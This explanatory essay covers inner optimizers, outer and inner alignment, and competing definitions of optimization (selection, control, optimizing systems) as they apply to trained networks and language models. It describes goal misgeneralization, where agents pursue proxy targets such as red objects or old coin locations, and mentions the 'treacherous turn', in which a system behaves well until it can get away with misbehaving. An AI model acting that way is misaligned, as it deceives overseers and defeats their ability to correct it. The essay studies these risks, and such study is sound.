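# Inner Optimizers and Outer Objectives: Why Training for Prediction Neither Requires Nor Rules Out Learned Optimization

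## Two levels of optimization: the training process and what it produces

In machine learning, engineers choose a criterion of good performance and run a training process that searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well on it, instead of writing the program's rules by hand. This search is a kind of optimization. The program it finds may also optimize when it runs. For example, a game-playing network might internally compare many possible moves and pick the best one. In that case, both the training process and the program it produced are optimizers, and the program may use a different criterion from the one the engineers chose for training.

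Much of the discussion of this possibility has concerned agents that act in an environment and collect rewards. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict text, which does not look much like planning.

### How a training process searches

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated steps. In each step, it computes the slope of the loss for every weight, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then shifts each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

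Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight increases by 0.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step takes the weight to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. The weight approaches 3, although each step uses only the slope at the current point. Large networks have billions of weights, and training usually estimates the slopes from a small random sample of examples at each step, but the procedure is otherwise the same. The loss depends on the network's outputs and, apart from crude penalties such as one on large weights, not on how the network computes them.

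Natural selection plays the same role for organisms, but no engineer chooses the criterion. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Darwin prepared readers for the idea by discussing human breeders, who select deliberately, before turning to nature's unconscious selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection require only that differences in reproduction be non-random, whether they are caused by a breeder's preferences or a drought.

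Natural selection doesn't compute slopes either. Mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, and as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter*, selection depends on a design's actual consequences, which nothing in the process imagines beforehand. In another essay, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes both natural selection and human intelligence as processes that hit very small targets in a large space of possibilities. He calls this an approximation, since neither evolution nor people have consistent preferences.

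Gradient descent and natural selection are both *outer optimizers*, processes that search for a system that scores well on some criterion, called the *outer objective*. For a network, the outer objective is the loss (or the reward), and for organisms it is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism spreads its genes, including through relatives.

### Prediction as the outer objective

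Almost anything that yields a score can serve as an outer objective. One option is predictive accuracy, usually measured by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A predictor that gave the true outcome a probability of 0.8 has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 nats.

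Log loss is also lowest, on average, when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose rain falls on 80% of days of a certain kind. A forecaster who always says 0.8 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, which is 0.50 nats. Always saying 0.99 lowers the loss on rainy days but raises it to 4.61 nats on dry ones, for an average of 0.93. Always saying 0.5 gives an average of 0.69.

Language models train on this score. In the procedure Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model starts with random weights and assigns a probability to each next token (a word or fragment of a word) given the tokens before it. Its loss is the average negative log probability of the real tokens, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the real text more likely. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI harness the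 intelligence that comes from training a predictor in this way on a very large body of data. Perplexity is the same score on a different scale, and its logarithm is the average log loss.

Developers are still working hard to improve on this objective. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code, held out from training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that.

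A finished chatbot has been trained to do more than predict. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) separates pretraining, the prediction stage, from a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Two outer objectives have therefore shaped the chatbot, and if it plans, we cannot tell from that alone which of them was responsible.

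### Optimized versus optimizing

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the standard vocabulary for the second level in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish what a training process has optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. Every trained system has been optimized to do something, but on their definition, which other researchers dispute, a system is itself an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it.

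Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as their example of something with a purpose but no goal. The cap keeps water in the bottle far better than no cap or a cap with a hole in it, but it runs no search. A human designer searched among possible shapes and materials to arrive at it. The example comes from Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, who credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against the idea that a system optimizes whatever would go much worse without it. By that test, his liver optimizes his bank balance, since without a liver he would be dead and earning nothing. Filan concluded that a better definition should involve a system's internal workings, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition does.

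Many trained networks are products of optimization but do no optimization themselves. Hubinger and colleagues note that this is generally true of image classifiers, which training heavily optimizes for low error. A network could also run a planning algorithm, predicting the results of several plans and searching for one that leads to a desired result. If training produced such a network, the network would be an *inner optimizer*. The term refers to the whole network, classified by the kind of algorithm it runs, and not to a small agent inside it.

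Human beings are the usual example. To a first approximation, evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out responses that selection has already tuned. Human brains also set goals and work out how to reach them, which is how people came to build computers, something no ancestor's genes prepared them for. These goals differ from what evolution selects for. People care about food, comfort, love and curiosity, and few care how common their alleles become. In the ancestral environment, acting on those motives tended to leave more descendants. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives two familiar cases where this no longer holds: contraception, and a taste for sweet food that once steered people to scarce nutrition and now makes them overweight.

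Hubinger and colleagues suggest that selection did not give humans a desire for fitness because such a desire would have been a clumsy way to run a brain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes much less computation. Early humans also had no sensory evidence that DNA existed, so the desire would have needed a built-in theory of genetics. The parallel with machine learning is loose, and Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it would not survive intense scrutiny. But evolution is something of an existence proof, since it is an outer optimizer that produced inner optimizers with objectives of their own.

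### Two objectives, and two ways to miss

The *inner objective* is the criterion an inner optimizer uses to choose among its options. Programmers write the outer objective, or train a model to supply it. Nobody writes the inner one; it is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training. In symbols, with θ for the weights and π for a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions), Hubinger and colleagues describe two nested maximizations:

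- θ* = the θ that maximizes the expected value of O_outer(π_θ)
- π_θ = the π that maximizes the expected value of O_inner(π | θ)

The second line assumes, for simplicity, that the inner optimizer optimizes perfectly. In the first line, training scores the policy π_θ, so O_inner affects the score only through the policy it leads to. Two inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score.

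This gives designers two separate problems. *Outer alignment* means getting the outer objective to match what they intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which outer alignment failed. Feedback made AI systems more persuasive to the people judging their answers but no more accurate.

The problem of *inner alignment* is getting the inner objective to match the outer one. It arises only if training has produced an inner optimizer, and it can remain even when the outer objective is exactly what the designers intended.

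Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" give identical scores in training. The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

| What the agent reaches | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
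|---|---|---|
| Training: a red door | 1 | 1 |
| Later: a blue door | 1 | 0 |
| Later: a red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

In the new mazes, an agent whose inner objective is "reach a door" goes to the blue doors. One whose inner objective is "reach something red" navigates just as skilfully but ends up at the wrong place. An agent might also get lost, which is an ordinary failure of skill. Training scores cannot distinguish the first two agents. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger argued that which of them training produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to produce some systems rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

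More informative training data would help with the doors, but it is not always enough. In another of the paper's examples, the reward depends on a lamp that always turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed, and never otherwise. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so a process that selects on behaviour does not favour either.

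Researchers have trained agents that fail in much the way the red-door agent would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In *What is inner alignment?*, alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a closer match. Koch, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow gem in a maze. When they then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently chose the star. These results show that an agent's skill can carry over to a new setting even when the intended target does not. They are weaker evidence about inner optimizers, because a network that had only learned to steer toward yellow would also end up at the star, without any search or represented objective.

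*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines alignment as a single gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, where the proxy includes both the training data and the loss function. By this definition, the red-door designers chose a bad proxy because their data contained no blue doors. Dividing the problem in two is more useful here because it distinguishes the criterion that training applies from any criterion the trained system applies.

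### Older names, and the open question

The idea is older than the 2019 paper. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* described how heavy optimization pressure can turn a system into an optimizer. It called such optimizers daemons and counted humans as daemons of natural selection. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates that article to about 2016 and traces a similar idea to an earlier mailing-list thread by Wei Dai. Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" because it came from discussions about humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. They used "mesa-optimizer" instead, from a Greek prefix they present as the opposite of "meta", and called the process above it the "base optimizer". The LessWrong Wiki's *Mesa-optimization* says that "inner optimizer" was also in use before "mesa-optimizer".

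Hubinger and colleagues wrote mostly about reinforcement learning, but they thought optimization could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system, depending on the task and the training process. *Deep Learning for Physicists* goes further and names next-word prediction as a case where it can happen. However, a predictor outputs only probabilities, so it seems to have no actions to choose among and no use for a plan. The example of evolution can't settle the matter, because reproductive fitness doesn't measure predictive accuracy. This leaves open whether having prediction as the outer objective affects whether an inner optimizer appears.

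## Selection and control: two senses of "optimization"

Whether a predictor can contain an inner optimizer depends partly on what counts as optimization. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant warned in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that "optimization" and "search" are ambiguous terms. A few months later, responding to Hubinger and colleagues, Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimization" for both *selection*, which tries many options and keeps the best one, and *control*, which steers a single course of events toward a target. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal search, so it covers selection but not control. Demski thought this choice was not obviously right.

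### Counting optimization in bits

Demski started from a measure that Yudkowsky had proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. If there are N outcomes in total, and n of them rank at least as high as the one the process achieved, then:

optimization power = log₂(N / n) bits

Suppose a process picks the eighth best of 1,024 options. Eight options are at least as good as its pick, counting the pick itself, so a random choice would do as well one time in 128. Since 128 is 2⁷, the process scores 7 bits. Picking the best option would score 10 bits, and picking the 512th best would score 1. Each extra bit halves the number of options that are at least as good as the one picked. When outcomes vary continuously, a measure of volume replaces the count.

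The result depends on which possibilities are on the list. If we add another 1,024 bad options, the same choice counts as 8 bits, although the process did nothing differently.

The measured amount of optimization also depends on how outcomes are ranked. If someone flips a coin 30 times, any sequence represents 30 bits of optimization by a hypothetical mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should call something an optimizer only if doing so shortens our description of events, even after counting the description of what it wants. Describing a wish for one particular random sequence takes about as long as writing out the sequence, so assuming such a mind doesn't shorten the description.

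Bits do not measure how good a result is, either. As *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) points out, an AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better.

### Trying many options, or taking one path

Demski asked what kind of "space of possibilities" these bits refer to. His main example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. The program constructs a candidate solution, scores it, changes it and scores it again. It keeps improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to help it escape from mediocre solutions, though less often as the run goes on. At the end it outputs a single answer. The simplest form of selection is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others. Natural selection is far more powerful than a filter because it repeats, while a filter gets only one pass.

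His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors pick up the target's heat, and it adjusts its course in response. It flies only one route, so it cannot try many and keep the best. The target is small only compared with all the other places where the missile could have ended up.

| | Selection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilities | The process can construct and try any of them | One happens, and the others remain hypothetical |
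| Feedback | A score for each option tried | Partial signals on the way, and a full result for one path only |
| Effect of earlier choices | None on how good the other options are | They change which options remain and how good those are |
| What counts | The final output | Every step |

An observer can't measure a controller's optimization in bits from the controller alone, and has to supply a baseline for what would have happened without it. Suppose a heating system keeps a room within a one-degree band. If the temperature could otherwise have been anywhere in a 32-degree range, with equal probability, the system's optimization measures log₂ 32, or 5 bits. If thick walls would have kept the temperature within an 8-degree range anyway, it measures only 3 bits. The observer may also have to infer how the outcomes are ranked, since a controller need not contain an explicit score for them.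 Demski therefore considers the measure fairly objective for selection and very subjective for control.

Later attempts to detect goals from behaviour ran into similar trouble. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is more goal-directed the better we can predict its actions by assuming it optimizes a stated objective. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze gets a high score, and one that wanders at random gets a low one. But if the maze contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, and we can't tell wandering from searching. Even a mouse that always reaches the cheese might be after that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If two mice are racing each other, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially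 with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think looking inside a system does not help decide how narrowly to specify its goal. This seems too strong for a program like simulated annealing, because a programmer wrote the scoring function and anyone can read it. The worry is more serious for trained networks, which contain no written scoring function.

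### From the thermostat to the chess program

Many systems fall between a bottle cap, which has no real sensors or moving parts, and a program that searches. Demski arranged some of them in a series.

A thermostat uses a feedback loop, sensing the temperature and switching the heating on or off to correct any error. Ordinary thermostats store the target temperature explicitly, but a feedback system does not have to. If a system has many sensors and many kinds of correction, it may have no single part that represents the target.

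Plants are like very complicated thermostats. They achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target. They have more range and flexibility than a thermostat, but they do nothing we would recognize as planning.

A guided missile can use a simple model of the world to track its target's position, and may also represent its objective within that model. Demski believed, though he wasn't sure about real missiles, that they do any planning with fixed formulas. Such a missile would work out how to reach a goal without comparing alternative plans, so it would not be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

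The chess program is also a controller, because it has to play each game well and every move affects what it can do next. But it chooses each move by searching through a great many possible moves and evaluating them, so it is an optimizer on both accounts.

So the 2019 definition puts the line between the missile and the chess program. Demski thought systems become "agent-like" earlier than that, although he did not claim there was one correct place to draw the line. The choice matters for safety because a controller with no internal search might still push powerfully toward a bad outcome. Demski expected such a controller to be less prone to a planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly, because that takes explicit reasoning about the future. But he said nobody understood such systems well enough to be confident about this.

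### How selection and control nest

The chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it. Demski describes this design as the best way known to build a very powerful controller. Hubinger and colleagues noted that the best game-playing programs of the time had a hand-coded tree search in the player, so training did not have to do all the optimizing in advance. Yudkowsky had already noticed the two levels of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he remarks that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a one-time effort for its programmers, whereas the machine had to optimize in every game.

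The two levels have different standards of success. A chess program does well as a selector if it finds moves that its own evaluation rates highly, and as a controller if it wins. A program with a faulty evaluation could search thoroughly and still lose. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory it represents, and he thinks people who mix up selection and control are often confusing the map with the territory.

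*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017) gives a detailed example of search inside a controller. In one of its illustrations, a system selects what force to apply to a spaceship. A component called the controller proposes a force, an "expert" (for instance, a simulation of the ship's trajectory) evaluates it, and the result goes into a memory that informs the next proposal. A separate "manager" determines whether each proposal goes to an expert or is carried out in the world. Proposals that go to the simulation are part of a selection process, since a bad one does the ship no harm, but a force applied in the world moves the ship irreversibly.

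Nesting also works the other way round, so that the outer optimizer selects and its product controls. Engineers can train a neural network to control a robot by running gradient descent in a physics simulation, where practice uses few resources. Natural selection also produces controllers, but the test is whether organisms survive in the real world.

A search can even contain a controller. An efficient search has to choose which option to evaluate next, and it can't recover the computing time each evaluation uses, so the aim is to reach a good option quickly in a single run. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, for example, model where good options are likely to be and use that model to pick new candidates. If each evaluation takes enough computing time, it may be worth having the controller run a second search of its own to plan the most informative test.

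Richard Ngo applies the distinction to people in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A musician selects an instrument and a piece to learn, then uses control to play the piece, making constant small corrections. Here selection is the outer loop and control is the inner one. Ngo speculates that the criteria for selection may come from a further control loop outside it, in which people constantly adjust their lives to maintain an idea of themselves, such as "I'm a good person", and choose the plans that fit it. This illustrates that either selection or control can be the outer loop.

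### Looking for the dividing line

The differences in the table above usually go together, but not always. Demski considered whether any one of them could serve as a definition and found problems with each.

The first candidate for what separates selection from control is perfect feedback. If checking an option takes no time or computation, a program can check them all and output the best, which is pure selection. As checking takes more time or computation, the program has to rely more on choosing well in advance. When it can't check anything, it has one attempt, as a controller does. However, Demski counts gradient descent and chess programs as selection, even though gradient descent usually works with noisy estimates of the loss and a chess program can't directly measure how good a move is. Conversely, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer gets perfect feedback but is still a controller.

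Optimization can count as control even when earlier choices don't affect later ones. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines whose odds are unknown but never change. Suppose machine A pays $1 on 60% of pulls and machine B pays $1 on 40%. Ten pulls on B don't change the later odds on either machine, but on average they earn the gambler $2 less than ten pulls on A. Demski classifies the problem as control because every pull is both a test and a real bet. If the pulls were free tests before a single real bet, only that bet would matter, and the gambler would be selecting.

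That suggests a third criterion, the distinction in computer science between offline and online algorithms. An offline algorithm can run for any length of time and make any number of bad attempts, since only the end result matters. An online algorithm has to perform acceptably throughout, often while conditions change. For example, training a network from scratch on a live website would be a bad idea because visitors would see its early mistakes. Demski thinks this criterion also explains a confusion about reinforcement learning. Researchers first thought of it as a way for an agent to learn while acting, which is online, but they now often use it offline to produce an agent for later deployment.

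Demski calls this the best definition so far, but evolution does not fit it. He regards natural selection as an obvious case of selection, yet it looks much more like an online process. It never reaches a final output, and the organisms it tests must survive while their environment changes.

Gradient descent is a borderline case too. David Manheim places it between selection and control in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019) because it moves through the space of options step by step, although he says it is still selection in almost all applications. He also finds its power hard to express in bits. Gradient descent can locate a nearby optimum very precisely and miss a much better region elsewhere, and nobody ranks the whole space to find out. In the comments on *Optimisation* (2026), an essay about a related distinction, one reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates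 and rejects nothing. Another replied that it in effect uses the slope to choose among all the small steps it could take. Ordinary training is selection by the offline criterion, since developers care about the finished weights and not the bad outputs along the way.

The last candidate is the difference between looking at a system's inside and looking at its effects, but we can look at both selection processes and controllers in either way. We call something a selection process because it generates options, evaluates them and keeps one, whereas a controller only has to be effective, whatever its mechanism. Still, engineers who ask how well a trained network will perform on new data are judging a selection process by how well its one output works in the world. And a decision theorist who describes a controller in terms of beliefs, goals and plans is analysing it as though it compared options.

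This led Demski to suggest, at the end of his essay, that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. Some objects suit one kind of analysis better, which would explain why the clusters seemed real. A game-playing program needs both: control analysis to predict whether it will beat a human opponent, and selection analysis to understand its search. Demski wrote that he was probably still somewhat confused about the issue.

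One reader of *On Goal-Models* treats the distinction between selection and control as a matter of degree, depending on how much a chooser has to predict. A dancer could learn six dances, perform them all for a coach and compete with the coach's favourite. This dancer only has to predict whether the judges will share the coach's taste. A dancer who picks one dance in advance also has to predict how well they will be able to perform it, so on this view their choice is closer to control. The view works well for intermediate cases, such as testing a robot in simulation, but it can't be used to determine whether a given system compares options internally.

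### Four other ways to divide optimization

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. This definition does not specify what an optimizer is like inside.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². The slope is 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 it is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the program moves to 1.004 and keeps climbing toward 1.414. If someone changes the value to 3 mid-run, the slope becomes 84, the next value is 2.916, and the program heads back down to the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. The basin is smaller than Flint describes.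 He includes every number the computer can store, but changing the value to −1 would send the program to −1.414.

A ball in a valley also counts as an optimizing system, since it rolls back to the bottom if someone pushes it partway up the slope. So does a tree, since it will regrow even after someone cuts it down to the base of the trunk. A satellite does not count, because after a push it follows a new orbit. The bottle cap does not count either, because it does not bring back water that has escaped.

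Flint says that we cannot divide the tree into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. For the same reason, he rejects Filan's puzzle about whether a liver optimizes its owner's bank balance. In his view, the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He contrasts these cases with a robot that moves a vase, where the two parts are easy to tell apart and a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it move the vase somewhere else.

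Flint's account handles plants and thermostats better than a definition based on search does. It also replaces part of Demski's problem with hypothetical baselines with an experiment in which we disturb the system and see whether it recovers. However, it counts a rolling ball as an optimizer. It also leaves unclear how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be, a difficulty the researcher Adam Shimi raised. If the target set leaves out just one configuration of the basin, calling the system an optimizer seems empty. Shimi wondered whether to compare the two sizes as a ratio, which would bring back a measure much like Yudkowsky's bits.

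John Wentworth, another researcher, objected that Flint's definition requires a process that unfolds from a starting point, whereas some optimization involves no gradual approach. Manheim had already added a third category, *direct solution*, to selection and control to cover such cases. In the previous section, gradient descent minimized the one-weight network's loss, (w − 3)², by moving w toward 3 in small steps. Setting the slope, 2(w − 3), to zero gives w = 3 without trying any other value.

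Manheim uses a rocket to illustrate the three categories, which he sees as points on a continuum. Engineers may settle the basic design by solving equations (direct solution), then compare many detailed designs in simulation (selection). The guidance system steers the rocket in flight (control). Direct solution, the category he adds, also helps describe Demski's guided missile, a controller that can calculate each correction by formula. It is less clear whether "direct" describes the problem or the method, since either algebra or gradient descent could minimize the same loss.

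Wentworth's own distinction concerns where the options are. Suppose you are searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. You could use a balance to compare each rock with the reference weight and then with the best rock so far, discarding the losers as you go. This is search in the territory. Or you could weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons on the numbers, which is search in the map. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so it can't be what distinguishes them.

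A map takes work to make but can serve many purposes. The same spreadsheet can later be used to find the lightest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight. It can't be used to find the prettiest one, and the results will be wrong if the scale was faulty. Using the balance requires fewer assumptions, but the weighing has to start again for each new task. This distinction handles evolution better than the offline criterion did, because evolution tests real organisms and so searches in the territory. It also explains why the possibilities seem clearer in selection than in control, since on Wentworth's view hypothetical alternatives always belong to some model. It doesn't provide a way to recognize a map inside a physical system, a question Wentworth leaves open.

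*Optimisation* draws a similar distinction between behaviour that selection has shaped and behaviour guided by predictions of its results. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic belong to the first kind, and a hacker looking for a way into a secure system belongs to the second. The essay argues that systems of the second kind can pursue their goals in new situations, as far as their model of the world allows, while products of selection often fail outside the conditions that shaped them. "Predictive" here means using predictions to choose actions, which a network trained to predict text might not do.

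Shimi prefers to set control aside and distinguish internal optimization, which is search, from external optimization, which is what Flint's optimizing systems do. Shimi at first thought internal optimization was a special case of external optimization, so that anything that searches would also be an optimizing system. Wentworth disagreed, because a search can use a model that doesn't match the world. For example, a route planner with a map of the wrong city may search well but never get its driver to the destination. Shimi replied that the search still drives the computer's own memory toward a particular result. That is true, but it treats the computer alone as the system, rather than the car in the city.

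For trained networks, Shimi's division is the most useful of these because it separates two questions that call for different evidence. Researchers have to examine the computation inside a network to find out whether it searches, but they can test whether it steers something outside itself toward a target by disturbing that thing and watching what happens. A text predictor could in principle compare several readings of an ambiguous sentence before giving its probabilities. That would be internal optimization even if it moved nothing outside the network toward a target.

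## Which learned systems count as inner optimizers

Suppose one text predictor compares several readings of a sentence against an internal objective, and another reaches the same probabilities through fixed rules of thumb. Their losses are identical, but only the first is an inner optimizer by the 2019 definition. Researchers disagree about whether this internal difference is the one that matters.

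### Why the 2019 definition looks inside the system

The search-based definition is still in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) describes an inner optimizer as a model that might search for a good answer by planning instead of memorizing one for each situation.

A definition based on behaviour would be easier to apply, since anyone can observe what a system does, but it would arguably include every object. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour its *behavioural objective*. A brick, for example, perfectly optimizes the uninformative objective "score 1 for whatever this brick does and 0 for anything else".

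Hubinger gave two more reasons on the AXRP podcast in 2021. First, when a system picks from a large space of options by some criterion, that criterion strongly influences what it does, so developers need a good one. Second, researchers want to estimate how often training will produce inner optimizers. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour, so behaviour ought to be easier to forecast. Hubinger replied that researchers can't tell from behaviour in training whether a network searches or relies on heuristics. That depends on inductive bias, so forecasting it requires facts such as how simple each algorithm is, and calling a network "well described as an optimizer" doesn't specify its algorithm.

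Hubinger's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that it was mostly heuristics, which gradient descent had selected because they won games, and that it had no very coherent objective of its own, even though it looked as if it was trying to win.

Inspecting a system's internals can also give a wrong idea of its objective. Filan imagined a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of the path and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes it. The labels suggest that the program maximizes path length, but it finds the shortest path. Hubinger said that the program's real objective is the negative of the labelled one, and that a tool that revealed only the labels would mislead researchers.

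Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge in their 2019 paper that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. They explain in a footnote that their real concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

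### What the definition leaves out

Humans are the standard example of inner optimizers, but Matthew Barnett argues in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that they don't meet the definition. He suggests that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when making a decision. Most of the selection happens when heuristics produce this short list, and he sees little reason to think the brain then scores the list against an explicit objective.

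One reader answered with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all the time. Carol never plans an escape but would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour watching the guards and planning escapes. If the prison has five layers of security that fail independently, each 90% reliable, Carol will find all five open once in 100,000 times. Bob will look for a plan that defeats all five together, so the prison's architect has to treat him like Alice. By this reasoning, people are inner optimizers if explicit search accounts for any appreciable part of what they do. Hubinger took a similar view on AXRP, saying that a brain couldn't run a massive search before every muscle movement but clearly searches at least sometimes. He still called humans a relatively non-central example.

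Barnett's second objection is harder to answer. Suppose reinforcement learning has trained a simple network in a maze of chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to get the reward. The network might follow a wall until it detects a key and then move toward it. It doesn't compare routes or represent an objective, but it collects keys competently, and it might keep doing so in mazes where keys no longer lead to reward. The result is the same as in the red-door example, but without an inner optimizer. Barnett prefers to talk about *malign generalization*, where a system trained to do one thing ends up doing another that is so bad we would prefer it to fail completely.

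Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, sympathized and was happy to drop the claim that trained systems are well described as optimizers. But he wanted to keep the claim that their goals can differ from the criterion used to select them, which makes sense on almost any account of what a goal is.

In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described three levels of worry. The most general covers any system that does something bad in new situations, for whatever reason. The middle level covers systems that we can sensibly describe as pursuing a goal other than the outer objective, whatever they contain. The most specific covers systems with an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world model and an explicit objective. Shah wanted researchers to test their proposed solutions against the middle level, and he was concerned that most readers of the 2019 paper worried about the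 most specific one.

### From search to lookup table

Demski's term *learned control* covers mostly the same systems as Shah's middle level. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), he distinguishes it from *learned search*, which the 2019 definition describes. Learned control includes any trained system that steers effectively toward an objective, whether by searching, by correcting errors like a thermostat, or by repeating memorized moves. Demski defines it this broadly because a system that searches and one that doesn't have the same consequences if they are equally effective, and safety researchers want to prevent those consequences.

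*Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* makes essentially the same point using AlphaGo, a Go program that combines a tree search with a network that suggests moves. Without the search, the network still steers the game toward positions where it is winning, even though its opponent is trying to stop it. The essay allows that in unfamiliar situations, systems made of heuristics may be more likely to lose their skill along with the intended objective, whereas a system that searches could remain skilful at pursuing the wrong objective.

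Demski also thinks "search" is too ambiguous to support a definition. He describes a continuum of strategies from brute-force search to the lookup table, which stores an answer for every input. A small problem illustrates this continuum. We want to make an open box with the largest possible volume by cutting equal squares from the corners of a square card 12 cm wide and folding up the sides. If the squares are x cm wide, the volume is x(12 − 2x)². The best cut is 2 cm, which gives 128 cubic centimetres.

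| Strategy | How it arrives at 2 cm |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Works out the volume for all 61 cuts from 0 to 6 cm in millimetre steps, and keeps the best |
| Heuristic search | Tries whole centimetres, then tries millimetre steps only around the best of those |
| Newton's method | Starts at 1 cm and uses the volume's slope and curvature to move to 1.83, then 1.99, then 2.00 |
| Calculus | Sets the slope to zero, which shows that the best cut is one-sixth of the sheet's width |
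| Decision tree | Cuts 1 cm if the sheet is less than 9 cm wide, 2 cm if it is between 9 and 15 cm, and so on |
| Lookup table | Finds "12 cm" in a stored list and reads off "2 cm" |

Brute-force search clearly compares options, unlike the lookup table. Newton's method also tries a series of possible cuts, but it uses the structure of the problem to try very few. Solving the problem with calculus involves real computation without trying any cuts. Demski says we don't have to draw a line between these methods, because learned control can include them all.

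Real networks may mix several of these strategies. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares such networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and relies on intuitions developed through years of explicit search. The essay argues that current networks are similarly made up of stacks of heuristics that contain or approximate bits of search. One reason is that a standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a procedure indefinitely before producing a token. It can partly get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps.

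The same essay points out that the 2019 definition might be too broad if read literally. Fitting certain statistical models to data could count as a search for good coefficients. Attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh earlier parts of a text, could also count as a search because it scans many inputs and narrows them down. On this account, optimization increases gradually from one generation of models to the next, with no threshold at which it begins.

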